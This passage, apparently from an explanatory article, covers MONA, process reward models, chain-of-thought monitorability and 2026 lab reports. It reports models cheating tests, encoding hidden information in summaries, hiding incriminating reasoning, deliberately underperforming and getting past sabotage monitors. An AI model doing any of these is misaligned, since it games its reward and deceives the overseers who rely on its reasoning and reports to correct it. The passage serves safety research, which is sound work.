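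MONA doesn't prevent cheating within one step either. The coding model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output. An agent also has an incentive to make a bad action look good to the overseer, and may be more likely to do so if it can argue for the action first. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, and don't recommend it for current ones.

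### Why rollout labels bring the outcome back

A PRM trained on rollouts also estimates how useful a step will be, but it learns this from what happened after similar steps. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such labels for MONA, including those of *Math-Shepherd*. They tested a related method on the loan task, in which a frozen model made the decision and the result served as the approval. The summary again carried the hidden nationality, because its tone influenced the frozen model too and led to decisions that scored well.

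Jia and colleagues proved that using rollout advantages as rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. This is helpful if the final check is reliable, but if cheating passes the check, the best policy still cheats.

An overseer could judge a step by something between their own prediction and the real outcome, such as a prediction market. But traders who noticed the hidden nationality would expect the loan decision to score well and bid up the price, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the price was high.

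Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing exact approval with trained classifiers. In the reference results for a neural-network agent, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training. With MONA and exact approval, it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time and never cheated. The best version with learned approval also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

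Heath attributes this to training for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The absence of cheating is weak evidence, because an agent that usually fails at the task may also fail at cheating, which is harder. Heath's overseer also included a classifier trained to predict cheating, whereas much of MONA's appeal is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise cheating.

### Rewarding the text that people read

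The steps in MONA are actions, such as submitting a set of tests, whereas a PRM usually scores lines of reasoning. A further objection is that scoring a model's reasoning may give it a reason to make that reasoning look good, which would make the reasoning less informative. This matters because the reasoning a model writes before answering, often called its chain of thought, is one of the few sources of evidence about why it acts as it does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring this text as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

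A step reward gives the model such a reason. Suppose a model solves the fraction problem by trying fractions equal to 2/5 until it reaches 14/35, but has learned that a PRM scores algebra higher. It could write the standard derivation, in which every line is valid, and get full marks. The reader would learn nothing about the trial and error that produced the answer. Penalising reasoning that reveals misbehaviour can also teach a model to hide that reasoning while still misbehaving.

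Rewarding explanations could also make the answers worse. Recchia and colleagues describe this problem in debate, a training method in which two models argue before a judge. A model may recognise the right answer from patterns that it can't put into words. Rewarding good arguments then favours the answer that is easier to defend. The same could happen with step rewards in any field where recognising patterns works better than explicit reasoning.

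Supporters of step feedback can reply that leaving the reasoning text unscored doesn't keep it honest. In the loan task, the reward for the final decision gave the model enough incentive to learn a hidden code, even when the monitor's penalty was reversed. If the outcome measure is easy to cheat, readable reasoning may reveal the cheating but doesn't stop training from reinforcing it.

### What laboratories said in 2026

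OpenAI has sided with the critics on this point. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which it published in March 2026, refers to an ongoing commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. OpenAI also tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. The frontier models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning on request may also struggle to disguise it.

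The evidence was worse by September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. But OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. If OpenAI kept its commitment, reasoning can become harder to monitor even when nobody rewards it directly.

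Such a commitment is also hard to keep in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts errors that Anthropic disclosed. One error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

OpenAI's commitment rules out using a PRM to reward a model's private reasoning, but not to reward tool calls or the steps of a finished solution written for the user. The same network writes both the private reasoning and the solution, so training on one may affect the other. A developer could also use a PRM only to choose among finished solutions.

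### Fields without clear steps

All these uses depend on someone being able to tell a good step from a bad one. The data in *FindTheFlaws* show how well experts can do this. Recchia and colleagues tested general models, not PRMs, so their results don't show whether a PRM trained on mathematics could do it in other fields.

In one of their datasets, two experts independently reviewed every sentence of arguments written by language models. In the surgery arguments, at least one expert objected to 1,077 sentences, and the other expert did not object to 44% of them. The share was 22% for arguments about the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language with formal rules. The experts often consulted outside sources, so haste is unlikely to explain the difference. A PRM for surgery would have to learn from labels that qualified people often disagree on.

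Another dataset contains difficult medical questions, and clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the answer in the official key. Recchia and colleagues couldn't tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed. Most of the models they tested were better than a single clinician at judging these solutions, but much worse than the experts on Lojban. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may do better.

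Experts had the most trouble with bad reasoning that led to a correct conclusion. Recchia and colleagues asked programmers to explain what was wrong with arguments about whether a piece of code worked. The programmers' explanations matched the reference explanation 59.6% of the time when the argument reached the wrong verdict, but 26.4% of the time when the verdict was right and the reasoning was flawed. The second figure was lower partly because the programmers disagreed about what the flaw was. Step labels are therefore least reliable for flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer, which is also where overseers most need them, because checking the final answer misses these errors.
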